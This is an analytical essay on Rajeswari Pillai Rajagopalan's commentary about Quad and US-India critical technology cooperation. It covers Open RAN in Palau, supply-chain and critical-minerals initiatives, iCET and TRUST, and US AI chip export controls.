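# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on the Quad and Indo-Pacific critical technology cooperation

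## Who is Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, and what is the Quad's technology working group?

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. She writes on Asian defence, nuclear security, outer space and technology. In *Critical technologies supply chains*, she argues that the Quad, the informal grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, needs a common approach to supplies because heavy dependence on one source, such as China, has left many countries exposed. These supplies are for "critical and emerging technologies", the official phrase for technologies that governments treat as vital to security and growth, such as semiconductors, AI, 5G and 6G mobile networks, quantum computing and biotechnology.

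According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) profile *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, she was an assistant director at India's National Security Council Secretariat from 2003 to 2007. She then joined the Observer Research Foundation, a large think tank in New Delhi, where she became director of its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. From July 2018 to July 2019 she was technical adviser to a United Nations group of governmental experts on preventing an arms race in outer space. In 2020 she co-chaired a panel on "strategic technologies" for an Indian government report on science policy. She wrote a weekly column for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, from 2018 to 2024. She now works at ASPI, which was the Quad governments' partner for their first technology investment forum, in Sydney in December 2022.

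India's Ministry of External Affairs, in its brief *Quad* (2026), traces the Quad to the four countries' joint response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Officials from the four countries first met in May 2007, on the sidelines of a regional forum in the Philippines, and did not meet again until November 2017. The ministry insists that the formal name is just "Quad", although Rajagopalan and many others have used the longer "Quadrilateral Security Dialogue". The Quad has no treaty or secretariat. Its members agree on a text, and each government then carries out its share with its own ministries and money. Foreign ministers began meeting in 2019 and leaders in 2021, and over time they set up about twelve working groups, according to ORF America's *A Streamlined Agenda as Quad Cooperation Continues*.

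One of those is the Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group, which the leaders created at their first summit on 12 March 2021. They asked it to coordinate on technical standards, help countries deploy 5G and buy it from a wider range of suppliers, watch for new technologies, and hold talks on technology supply chains. Digital Watch, in *Australia, India, Japan, and USA create critical and emerging technology working group*, lists one more task from the founding text, a statement of principles on how to design, develop and use technology.

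The group was busy for a while. As it neared its second anniversary, an Observer Research Foundation commentary (not by Rajagopalan) described subgroups on AI, 5G, biotechnology, semiconductors and supply chains that each met monthly, with Japan leading the one on 5G. The commentary ended with the question of whether the four countries could move from holding summits to acting jointly.

### The July 2022 article

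Rajagopalan wrote *The Growing Tech Focus of the Quad* (2022) for The Diplomat, and the Observer Research Foundation republished it. The article covers three summits in order and mostly relays official statements, often word for word. Her own opinions take up a few sentences and are easy to miss.

After describing the working group's founding, Rajagopalan discusses the technology principles that the Quad leaders issued in September 2021. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021) has the full text, under three headings: universal values; trust, integrity and resilience; and healthy competition with international collaboration. The leaders backed freedom of expression and privacy, and opposed the use of technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression". They wanted suppliers to build secure systems and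 called the theft of technology a common problem. They invited every nation to sign up to the principles but included no means of enforcing them.

They also named no country. The Hindu observed at the time that none of the summit's statements mentioned China, though it "loomed large" in many of the outcomes. Rajagopalan writes that the stress on trust and transparency made sense given the history of technology theft and intellectual property disputes involving China, and that recent years had shown the danger of depending too much on China. This is her interpretation of the text, and a fair one, since it is hard to think who else the leaders had in mind.

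At the same summit, the leaders set up contact groups on technical standards for advanced communications and AI, to work on both the standards and the research that precedes them. They began a semiconductor initiative to map production capacity and find weak points. They opened a dialogue between officials and industry on Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with parts from several suppliers. They also created a group of senior cyber officials and a working group on space.

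Rajagopalan adds most on space, as her UN work would suggest. The four countries had agreed to consult on norms, principles and rules for keeping outer space usable in the long term. She calls this "in a sense, a departure" for India. By her account, New Delhi had traditionally worked with the mostly non-aligned countries at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and sought legally binding, verifiable agreements. Now it was discussing voluntary norms with the United States and two of its allies. She suggests this was "possibly" because India had grown worried about security in space and wanted stronger rules from wherever it could get them.

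The last summit she covers is the one in Tokyo in May 2022. The leaders announced a memorandum of cooperation on 5G suppliers and Open RAN and a statement of principles on technology supply chains, and reported that the mapping of chip capacity was under way. They also announced an International Standards Cooperation Network, which she calls an "as-yet-mysterious" body. This is the only time in the article that she signals that an announcement had little substance yet.

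Rajagopalan calls the new focus "much needed" given the technology competition with China. She also calls writing new rules for these technologies a "key imperative", and she expected the Quad to keep stressing it. She does not discuss how four governments would get anyone to follow such rules, which depends on the kind of rule. Political principles like those of 2021 are not binding. Technical standards have real force because they determine whose equipment works with whose, but engineers and companies settle them in international bodies, and the Quad leaders had themselves endorsed an "industry-led, consensus-based" process. The four governments can at most bring a common position to those bodies.

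According to other commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, India surprised its Quad partners by promoting 5Gi, its own variant of the 5G standard, and pressed 3GPP, the main mobile standards body, to include it in the global specification. India succeeded partly because of the influence it had gained in coalitions such as the Quad.

### What "trusted" means

The word "trusted" appears in nearly everything the Quad publishes on technology, but the leaders have never fully defined it. In 2021 they expected suppliers to be "trustworthy, transparent, and accountable", which is still vague. They came closest to a definition in the supply-chain principles of May 2022, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Common Statement of Principles on Critical Technology Supply Chains*.

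Those principles cover security, transparency, autonomy and integrity. Under security, makers should build protection into their products from the start. Under transparency, they should be open about what they have done, so that buyers can spot risks and bottlenecks. Under autonomy and integrity, which share a heading, governments undertake to work with industry to assess whether a supplier acts ethically and within international law. Governments should also find out how independent the supplier is, make sure that no foreign influence could stop it from making its own decisions, and know how it might access a customer's systems and data. A trusted supplier is one that upholds autonomy and integrity in this sense.

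A company could sell flawless equipment and still fail this test if a foreign government could give it orders. That is the usual worry about Chinese telecoms firms, and it explains how "trusted" came to mean "not Chinese" in practice. But the leaders named no firms and appointed nobody to check suppliers. They called the principles voluntary and affirmed each country's right to make its own decisions about suppliers, so the four governments could apply the same principles and produce four different lists. An American supplier might also have trouble passing the test if it were taken literally, because the US government can restrict what the company sells abroad.

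### Open RAN and Palau

Open RAN is the Quad's main attempt to turn this idea into equipment. A radio access network (RAN) connects phones to a mobile operator's core network. It consists of the radios on the masts and the hardware and software that run them. Traditionally, an operator buys all of this from one company. The parts communicate through that company's own interfaces, so changing one part may mean replacing them all. A cheap first contract with a Chinese supplier can therefore leave an operator dependent on that supplier for many years.

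The remedy is to standardise the interfaces. If every maker's radio can work with every other maker's software, the operator can mix suppliers and drop one without rebuilding the network. Rajagopalan takes this account from the Open RAN Policy Coalition, a group of companies that promotes the technology, and doesn't test its case. An obvious objection is that more suppliers mean more connections for an attacker to exploit. The Quad produced its own security report in response and, as far as its published record shows, did not commission an outside one. In 2023, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summarised the report as finding that Open RAN can be built as securely as a traditional network.

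That is a claim of equality, so the security case for Open RAN depends on who the suppliers are. Open interfaces do not settle that, because a Chinese firm could build to them as well as any other, and someone still has to decide which firms may bid.

The Quad has tried the whole scheme in Palau, an island state of roughly 18,000 people in the western Pacific. The leaders announced the project at their 2023 summit, and the US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) paid for technical advice to the state operator, the Palau National Communications Corporation. USTDA had said in an earlier notice that Open RAN might bring island countries benefits such as lower costs and more competition among suppliers. Palau chose its suppliers in February 2026, almost three years after the announcement. USTDA's *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers* reported that they included three American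 companies and that the new equipment would secure the network against "high-risk technology providers".

The Quad governments have put $20 million into the effort, according to UNI's *Quad nations commit USD 20 million to secure telecom infra in Palau*. That is more than $1,000 per resident. For that money, Palau gets a 4G and 5G network that replaces its existing one and covers the whole population. The operator's announcement, *PNCC Building Next-Generation Mobile Network to Transform Connectivity Across Palau* (2026), which the Pacific telecoms association PITA carried, described the network as under construction and gave the end of March 2027 as the date for full operation.

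It will be the first commercial Open RAN network in the Pacific Islands. USTDA hopes that other islands will copy it, but it is doubtful that they can without a similar subsidy. Palau also has not yet shown that Open RAN ends dependence on a single vendor. To show that, an operator would have to replace one company's part with another's, at a tolerable price, some years into the network's life. The "trusted" language also tends to obscure the project's commercial side. The US State Department's note on the project, which RF Globalnet reproduced as *Quad Supports First Open RAN Deployment In The Pacific* (2026), listed new business for American companies among the benefits.

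### The later record, and whether the group still meets

The standards network that the Quad launched in 2023 turned out to be a modest arrangement for sharing information. The Australian government said at the time that it was meant to improve the four countries' "situational awareness, coordination, and influence" in standards bodies. That year the leaders also published *Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*, which repeated their support for an industry-led process, and they welcomed a private network of investors in these technologies.

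By 2026 the list was shorter and more concrete. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, and a *Factsheet* (2026) from Australia's Minister for Foreign Affairs listed four items under critical and emerging technology. The first concerned Palau. The second was a new project on standards for the next generation of mobile networks, mainly 6G. The third was a workshop to write a "translation guide" between the members' digital identity standards, so that companies and public bodies can work across borders. The fourth was AI-ENGAGE, a farming programme with just over $6 million for six research projects. The 6G project is closest to what Rajagopalan asked for in 2022, and its timing is sensible because a standard is much easier to influence before companies have built to it. But the ministers recorded only that the four countries "intend to collaborate".

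The ministers met again in Atlanta on 31 October. Jha (2026), in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*, reported that they would pick priority countries for 5G, 6G and Open RAN and compile a list of trusted 5G projects. They also promised to launch an effort to find choke points in the supply of chips and AI hardware. Apart from the addition of AI hardware, this effort closely resembles the mapping exercise their leaders launched in September 2021, which should have been well advanced five years later.

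There is no public sign that the working group met under that name in 2026. The May factsheet has a technology section but does not mention the group. The leaders' text from Manila on 17 November, which the Prime Minister of Australia published as *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), endorses a new fund for AI access in the region but does not mention the group either. By contrast, there is a public record of the Quad's cyber officials meeting in Singapore on 13 October. The Pioneer's *Quad hold cyber meet in Singapore, focus on regional resilience* (2026) names the chair and each country's delegate, citing a Japanese government release.

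Officials often meet without announcing it, so the lack of announcements proves little. The United States Studies Centre, in *How the Quad can deliver in a new strategic era*, counted at least one engagement a month at working-group level during the first year of Donald Trump's second term, though that figure covers every subject. Critical and emerging technologies were also on the agenda when senior officials from the four countries met in New Delhi on 3 September 2026, as INDIA New England News reported in *Quad Officials Review Maritime Security, Technology and Economic Cooperation* (2026). The work evidently continues, most likely through separate projects and the senior officials who oversee them, with the working group either dormant or too minor to mention.

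Some of its old subjects may also be leaving the Quad altogether. The German Marshall Fund's *The Quad Is Back* records complaints that the ministers gave technology less attention in May than before. One explanation it offers is that earlier efforts on AI and semiconductors may shift to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the AI supply chain that India joined in February 2026. That would leave the Quad with mobile networks and technical standards, two of its four original tasks.

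## Why does she want the Quad to secure supply chains together?

Rajagopalan has made a fuller case for securing supplies than for any of the Quad's other technology tasks. She made it in a three-page paper for the September 2023 Quad Tech Network Dialogue, part of an Australian government-backed programme that connects researchers and officials from the four countries. She gives most of her premises only a sentence or two, and some of her examples are weaker than others she could have used.

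She starts with China's concentration of manufacturing, which other countries depend on for many goods. The pandemic exposed the danger of that dependence. In her view, the commercial risk became a political one when China began "weaponising" its position. Her evidence is China's ban on exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. She doesn't date the ban, but *The Quad’s role in shifting to resilient technology supply chains and energy*, Lisa Curtis's companion paper for the same event, places it in 2010, during a maritime dispute. Rajagopalan's example was therefore thirteen years old, and her footnote for it cites a 2023 news article about a different measure, a ban that China was considering on exports of magnet technology.

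Later events support her argument better. According to Business Standard's *The import factor*, China's magnet exports to India fell to a five-year low in May 2025, and Indian electric vehicle makers faced production delays. When China resumed sales, it required Indian buyers to certify that they would not re-export the material to the United States. The buyers complied, so companies in one Quad country helped China enforce a restriction on another.

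Her third premise is that governments have mostly responded alone or in pairs. Geological agencies in Australia and the United States look for minerals together, India and Japan process rare earths through a joint project called Toyotsu Rare Earths, and several countries have separately banned the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. She also lists "the US Quad Critical Minerals Partnership Act" as if it were in force, but Curtis records only that senators introduced it in March 2022. A bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by the end of the two-year congressional term, and that term ended in January 2023.

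She also cites the Supply Chain Resilience Initiative of Australia, India and Japan as a sign that countries had begun to act, and dates the decision to set it up to October 2020. But in a June 2023 column, three months before the dialogue, she wrote that the initiative was "yet to come to fruition".

She concludes from this record that the Quad's members would do better by combining their efforts, because larger groups act more effectively. She doesn't explain why size would help, and whether it does depends on the task. Building a new source of supply takes mines, refineries, factories and customers, and no Quad member has enough of all four. Size matters less for denying China a technology, because that requires every country that makes the technology to take part, and members that don't make it add little.

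Her last premise is that closer cooperation "will not pan out organically". Governments must choose it, and she thinks this is especially true of India because of "its history and structural factors". The history is presumably India's long practice of non-alignment. She does not name the structural factors, but *The U.S. escalates chips war with China* (2023), a longer paper she wrote for the Observer Research Foundation, suggests what they might be. Chip plants need land, steady power, clean water and skilled workers, and she writes that India has found land especially hard to acquire and has "a talent deficit".

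She makes four recommendations to the Quad:

- Act jointly more often to secure supplies of critical technologies.
- Discuss how to limit the collateral damage from sanctions and export controls, whether the United States and its partners impose them or China does.
- Build skills, in semiconductors for example, within the Quad and among like-minded countries.
- Move "aggressively" on standards for telecoms networks.

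### Chips and the Micron case

Semiconductors are her main example of both joint action and its drawbacks. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation because very few companies make this equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan make other important tools. Rajagopalan says the United States negotiated with both countries for about two years, while they held back for fear of harming their own companies. It also threatened "extraterritorial measures" against partners that did not follow its lead. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the controls in late January 2023.

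Only two of those three countries belong to the Quad. Curtis notes that Australia has no large chip industry and sees India's potential in testing and packaging, so neither country could have added much to a ban on equipment. The best example of joint action in Rajagopalan's paper therefore took place outside the Quad, and it worked because the right countries took part. That weakens Rajagopalan's general claim about larger groups, at least for export controls.

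Even if the right countries worked together, they could only slow China down. In April 2023 Rajagopalan judged that the United States was on top "at least for the time being", but she reported that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, said it was producing 7-nanometre chips without ASML's most advanced machines. China had spent about $150 billion on its chip industry between 2014 and 2020. Rajagopalan in 2024 quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who warned that cutting China off would force its engineers to become more innovative. In *AI Chips for China Face Additional US Restrictions* (2024), for The Diplomat, she acknowledged that companies "may have a point about the economic illogic" of ever tighter controls, but expected politics to prevail.

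China also retaliated. In May 2023 its internet regulator, citing security grounds, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker. Rajagopalan mentions the case briefly and draws from it the most original proposal in her paper, that the Quad should prepare plans to help "innovation leaders" harmed by Chinese retaliation.

The idea resembles mutual insurance. China can punish one company with little harm to itself and frighten the rest, and the threat would be weaker if four governments shared the loss. But she does not say what the help would be or who would pay for it. Indian and Japanese taxpayers might object to compensating an American company for the results of American policy. Japan is also strong in memory chips, so its own manufacturers could gain from Micron's lost sales. The Quad has not visibly taken up the proposal,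 and the Australian foreign minister's factsheet of May 2026 lists nothing like it. Micron did announce an $825 million assembly and testing plant in the Indian state of Gujarat during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Washington in June 2023, but Curtis does not link it to any Quad scheme.

Her recommendation on collateral damage is more even-handed than the Quad's language because it covers harm from American controls as well as Chinese ones. Shalal (2026) reported in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* that the foreign ministers, meeting in Atlanta in October 2026, expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion through "arbitrary export restrictions". They did not name China, though the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters that the behaviour came "repetitively from one country". The word "arbitrary" presumably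 lets the United States condemn China's export controls while keeping its own.

### Telecoms: dependence and compromised networks

Rajagopalan has two objections to Chinese telecoms equipment, and they call for different remedies. The first is that countries may come to depend on a single supplier. China has supported Huawei with state money and promoted it worldwide as a supplier of 5G, and a country that relies on one source for its networks is vulnerable if that source withholds parts or raises prices. A dominant supplier from any country would pose the same risk. A buyer can reduce it by using several suppliers, one of which could be Chinese.

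She also objects that the equipment could be used to compromise communications security in the countries that install it. Adding suppliers does not solve this, because a single compromised component may be enough. A government has to inspect the equipment, limit where operators may install it, or exclude the supplier. She offers no evidence in the paper of a specific breach, so her argument rests on what a supplier under Chinese influence could do.

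She asks for standards that ensure "openness, diversity and security", as though the same standards would bring all three. Open interfaces help with openness and diversity but, as in Palau, they do not determine which companies to trust.

### Taiwan and the wider Indo-Pacific

In *Could Semiconductors Tip the India-Taiwan Scale?* (2022), a column for The Diplomat, Rajagopalan cites an industry estimate that Taiwan supplies 75 per cent of the chips in India's smartphones and similar devices. She also argues that India should move closer to Taiwan because of its experience of relying too much on a single source. A 75 per cent share is already heavy reliance on a single source, so her argument makes more sense if she objects mainly to depending on an adversary. But depending on a friendly supplier is risky too, since a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would stop the chips even if Taiwan's government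 wanted to keep supplying them.

She expected chip manufacturing to lead to closer Indian ties with Taiwan in other fields, including politics. She pointed to an agreement between the Gujarat government and a joint venture of India's Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn as a possible "sign of things to come". Foxconn withdrew from the venture in July 2023, but another Taiwanese company, PSMC, later agreed to provide technology for a plant that India's Tata group is building in the same state. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was still putting the West or Taiwan itself ahead of India.

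The other column concerns a much larger group, the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF), whose 14 members include all four Quad countries. In May 2023 the members largely finished negotiating a supply chain agreement. It provides for a council to plan for critical sectors, a network through which members can ask one another for help in a crisis, and a board on labour rights. In *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Reaches Supply Chain Agreement* (2023), also for The Diplomat, Rajagopalan writes that it is "impossible to completely decouple from China" and that more such groupings will be necessary. So she wants to reduce the risk from trade with China but does not expect to end that trade.

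She predicted that the members would conclude the agreement "sooner than later", and they signed it in November 2023, according to the Center for American Progress's *The IPEF Supply Chain Agreement Is a Win for U.S. Industrial Policy*. When negotiations finished earlier that year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had questioned in *Assessing IPEF’s New Supply Chains Agreement* how binding or effective it would be. An emergency contact network is useful in a shortage, but someone still needs to have spare factory capacity. Fourteen governments with very different ties to China can agree to share information far more easily than they can agree to pay for that capacity.

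### The minerals initiative as a test

The Quad came closest to following her first recommendation in July 2025, when its foreign ministers launched the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative. They warned that relying on any one country for processing and refining exposed industries to "economic coercion, price manipulation and supply disruptions", according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026). She had made a similar argument two years earlier, though there is no evidence that her paper influenced them.

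The four Quad countries get 55 to 80 per cent of their imported key minerals, batteries and magnets from China, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026), the report of an expert workshop that the centre organised with the US State Department. Australia also relies on China as a buyer, sending it 95 per cent of its lithium exports. Rajagopalan writes only about dependence on Chinese supplies, but a country can be just as vulnerable to losing its main customer.

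The workshop report also provides the economic reasoning that her paper lacks. Subsidised Chinese producers can keep prices so low that rivals lose money for years. Investors in an ordinary mine expect a return of at least 15 per cent, and they want more from a critical minerals project because its prices swing and it has few buyers. A mine therefore needs a customer who promises to buy its output, and ideally a minimum price. But the refineries and magnet factories that would buy it need a secure supply before anyone will finance them. The four Quad governments could solve both problems by pooling their demand and guaranteeing purchases, which would be hard for Australia alone because most of the manufacturers are elsewhere.

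In May 2026 the ministers adopted a framework for the initiative, with a headline figure of $20 billion. In the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad critical minerals initiative Framework* (2026), the partners only "intend to mobilize up to" that amount, from governments and private investors, through "new and existing efforts". The text has no breakdown by country and no deadline. The United States Studies Centre calls this a commitment, which is too strong.

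Existing national programmes could account for the whole $20 billion. Fitzgerald reported in *Quad members unveil $20bn critical minerals initiative* that the US government says it has already supported minerals projects with more than $30 billion, including letters of interest as well as loans and investments. An American stockpile called Project Vault has $10 billion in initial funding from the US Export-Import Bank. If the Quad counts such programmes, it could announce success without any new spending. There seems to be no public tally of spending under the framework, though the ministers' factsheet from the same day mentions a total of a little over $25 million that the partners are already providing for energy technology supply chains.

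Most existing projects involve two or three countries. Australia and Japan have the only complete supply chain for heavy rare earths outside China, from mine to magnet, through the Australian company Lynas. India and Japan are trying to build a second one, and Australia, Japan and the United States are working together to recover gallium, a metal used in chips. This supports Rajagopalan's description of how governments act, but it also suggests that small groups can achieve a lot without the Quad. To prove her right, the initiative would have to finance something these partnerships could not.

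American policy may make that harder. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that President Donald Trump's preference for bilateral deals could fracture the coalition. The United States signed a separate minerals agreement with India around the time of the Quad meeting in May 2026. But the Quad also launched its initiative and adopted the framework under Trump, so his approach has not prevented joint agreements. Bilateral deals could even help if governments planned them so that each one filled a different gap in the same supply chain.

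Without such a plan, the partners may duplicate one another's work. Jeffrey Bean, a technology policy fellow at the Observer Research Foundation's American branch, told Business Standard that if every country responds to China's dominance by doing "the same thing", they will probably all fail. Curtis had already proposed that each Quad member focus on what it does best, and the workshop participants wanted a joint study of each country's capabilities, starting with rare earths, battery minerals and chip materials. This advice is sensible, but each government also wants refineries and jobs at home, and a study can't resolve which governments should forgo them.

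India has the world's third-largest reserves of rare earths but lacks the capacity to refine them, and Bean puts its import dependence for rare earths and other critical minerals at "well above 90 per cent". The initiative is little more than a year old and a refinery takes years to build, so this dependence is little evidence against it, but it does show that India most needs help with refining. Business Standard suggests that India could get refining technology through Pax Silica, although the United States has largely stopped refining at home. China restricts access to its methods and, by one estimate that the United States Studies Centre cites, holds almost 60 per cent of the patents on rare earth production. India's best source of know-how within the Quad may therefore be Japan, which was already its partner in rare earths when Rajagopalan wrote her paper.

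## What does she see in the US-India technology initiative, and what does it mean for AI and defence?

India's most ambitious technology programme with another Quad member has been the bilateral US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Joe Biden announced it in May 2022, and officials held its first meeting in Washington at the end of January 2023. The two countries' national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, ran the initiative themselves.

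This was an unusual job for national security advisers, since much of the agenda concerned universities and factories. But technology trade between the two countries depends on many departments. In the United States, the State Department licenses arms exports and the Commerce Department licenses most other sensitive goods. In India, separate ministries handle telecoms, electronics and defence. A national security adviser answers directly to the president or prime minister and can press all of them for a decision. *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024), an assessment for the think tank Carnegie India, credits this "uncommon stewardship" with giving the initiative some agility.

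### The February 2023 article

*iCET* (2023), which Rajagopalan wrote for The Diplomat, covers the initiative's first meeting. As in her Quad article from the previous year, she mostly relays official statements, in this case a White House fact sheet, and adds about five sentences of opinion.

The US National Science Foundation signed an arrangement with Indian science agencies to expand joint research on AI, quantum technologies and advanced wireless. The US and Indian governments also set up a body to coordinate quantum research among companies, universities and officials, and planned to work on technical standards in line with democratic values.

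High-performance computing was more sensitive. It uses very large machines that can forecast the weather, simulate weapons and train AI models, and the United States restricts exports of the technology because of its military uses. The Biden administration promised to work with Congress "to lower barriers" to exporting the technology and source code to India.

The two countries planned to encourage joint ventures in India on "mature" chips and on packaging. Mature chips have larger, older circuits and go into products such as cars and appliances. Packaging means enclosing a finished chip and adding its external connections. These ventures would not enable India to make the advanced processors that train AI models, but they are a reasonable start for a country with little chip manufacturing. Rajagopalan calls this part of iCET "particularly important for India", and quotes Modi's forecast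 that Indian chip consumption would pass $80 billion by 2026 and $110 billion by 2030.

In defence, officials were writing a roadmap for joint development and production, beginning with jet engines and munitions. General Electric had applied for permission to work with India on engines, and the US government promised an "expeditious review". Rajagopalan expects engines to be "a remarkable area for cooperation" because India is generally weak in them. The governments also planned long-term research on maritime security and on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. She reports the munitions and surveillance plans without comment.

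Her main conclusion is that the relationship is on "firm footing" and that, because of China, New Delhi has begun to "shun its old hesitations" about embracing the United States, "at least in areas where it maximizes India's benefits". She doesn't list the hesitations, which presumably include India's tradition of non-alignment and its memory of American sanctions after its 1998 nuclear tests. She describes India as a selective partner that wants engines and chip plants but has not agreed to side with Washington on everything.

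Rajagopalan writes that China "has received the message". She quotes an editorial in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, that called iCET a case of "same bed, different dreams", an idiom for partners who live together but want different things. She ends the article there, without responding to the editorial.

She partly concedes the point in her qualification, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari give more evidence for it. They report that some people in Washington ask whether India can help the United States beat China to technological dominance, whereas India mainly wants economic development and factories. The partnership can still work, since a chip plant in Gujarat serves both aims. The difference would matter more if Washington expected India to join restrictions on China that hurt Indian companies.

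### What became of the promises

In October 2024 Chaudhuri and Bhandari, who had joined many iCET meetings, concluded that the initiative "is delivering". They acknowledge that nobody can say for certain which results it caused, because officials feel pressure to "pad" joint statements and iCET also took in deals that predated it. They also heard talk of "iCET fatigue", partly because the governments had announced more than they could carry out.

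Chaudhuri and Bhandari's best example is Micron's assembly and testing plant in Gujarat. The Indian and Gujarat governments are paying 70 per cent of its $2.75 billion cost, and Micron is paying the remaining $825 million. India also settled the company's tax treatment in less than six months, when comparable agreements can take six years. Chaudhuri and Bhandari credit coordination between the two national security councils, and suggest that Micron wanted to diversify after China restricted its products in May 2023. Micron announced the plant only a month later, so the talks must have begun before the restrictions, but these can only have strengthened the case for the plant.

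This is probably the closest anyone has come to carrying out Rajagopalan's proposal to help companies that China punishes. However, only India paid, and it did so to get a factory.

Progress on other promises has varied. Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, said in 2023 that it would train 60,000 Indian engineers, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected about 2,800 students to benefit in 2024. At that rate the training would take more than twenty years, though they expected enrolment to grow. The governments' plan to train an Indian astronaut at NASA went well, and Shubhanshu Shukla flew to the International Space Station in June 2025.

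The engine project has been slow. In June 2023 General Electric signed a memorandum with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), India's state-owned aircraft maker, on producing its F414 fighter engine in India. It is unclear whether the two companies had signed a final production contract by early December 2026, almost four years after the "expeditious review" began. Rana (2026), in *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters*, reported in June that GE had asked for a steep price increase on the F414s for prototypes of the AMCA, India's planned stealth fighter. The request shows how weak India's bargaining position is while it has no fighter engine of its own, though it doesn't settle whether joint production will go ahead.

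Separately from the joint project, India is buying GE's F404, an older and less powerful engine, ready-made for its Tejas Mk-1A fighter. According to Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026), the company was due to deliver five more by the end of December, for a total of 20 in the year. Even this simpler arrangement has had problems. The Tejas programme was more than two years late by June, when, as Rana reported, one of six engines failed to meet the acceptance standard.

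### Will Washington share its best technology?

Critics of optimism like Rajagopalan's have long argued that the United States will not share its latest military technology, least of all with India, which is not a treaty ally and still operates many Russian weapons.

The engine project gives the objection some support. Rajagopalan writes that GE applied to "jointly develop" engines, but the F414 is a finished American design that first flew on a US Navy fighter in the 1990s. By building it under licence, HAL's workers would learn to make and assemble difficult parts, but Indian engineers would learn much less about designing an engine, which they would need to know to develop the next one. GE also has a commercial reason to keep that knowledge to itself, whatever the US government decides.

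India could still gain a great deal from a thirty-year-old design, because its own Kaveri engine, in development since the 1980s, never produced enough thrust for the Tejas. Rajagopalan claimed only that cooperation would be remarkable given India's weakness, which would be true even of an older engine, provided the companies build it.

The record on computing fits her view less well. In January 2025, two years after promising to lower barriers for India, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies and partners, including Australia and Japan, but not India. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it, but for a few months American policy had placed India in a lower category than Australia and Japan, its fellow Quad members.

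### TRUST and Pax Silica

On 13 February 2025 Modi and President Donald Trump replaced iCET with TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. The national security advisers still steer it. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, in *US - India TRUST Initiative*, presents it as a broader programme with new fields such as critical minerals, biotechnology, energy and space, but most of these were already part of iCET. Rajagopalan's 2023 article mentions biotechnology, rare earth processing and space under iCET, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari list clean energy among its priorities.

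TRUST differs more from iCET on AI. iCET emphasised joint research, but the main AI item in TRUST is a roadmap for building "U.S.–origin" AI infrastructure in India. The roadmap identifies obstacles in areas such as finance, electricity, network connections and permits. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says the governments expected milestones by the end of 2025 but records no result.

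India would get investment and computing power from this, and American companies would get access to a very large market. But India would also depend more on American chips, and, as with Taiwan's chips, that can be risky even when the supplier is friendly. Washington can change the terms quickly, as it did when it abandoned the cap.

India then joined Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and computing. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan and Australia among the first members, and India signed in February 2026 during an AI summit in New Delhi. All four Quad countries now belong to it, as does South Korea, a leading maker of memory chips. Its membership suits this work better than the Quad's because the Quad lacks several of the countries that matter most in chips. For India, though, joining is a political commitment, and the factories and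 technology would have to come through separate deals.

### Her writing on AI chips

Rajagopalan deals with AI most directly in two pieces on American export controls. In the first, an April 2023 paper on the "chips war", she explains the October 2022 controls using an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who argued that the United States was trying to block China at four points. It would stop China from buying the best AI chips, designing its own with American software, manufacturing them with American equipment, and building such equipment out of American components, with each step closing a way around the one before.

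The paper also explains why the controls apply to all of China. The Obama administration had barred sales of high-end Intel chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the military got them through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms share technology with the armed forces, made it very hard to sell to civilian firms without also supplying the military. Rajagopalan reports that American officials therefore decided the only reliable way to keep the chips from the military was to stop selling them to China altogether.

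This was costly, because China bought about $180 billion of the $574 billion in chips sold worldwide in 2022. Rajagopalan also understates one of China's investments in its own industry. She converts 1 trillion yuan to $1.45 billion, but the correct figure is about $145 billion. The error matters a little because the larger investment makes it more plausible that China could eventually catch up.

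Her second piece, the April 2024 Diplomat column, covers a further tightening of the rules, which now also applied to laptops containing the restricted chips. She quotes at length the US government's reasons, which were that advanced AI could improve "the speed and accuracy of military decision making", planning and logistics, and could help with electronic warfare, radar and intercepting signals. Meanwhile, China was phasing out Intel and AMD processors from government computers in favour of Chinese ones.

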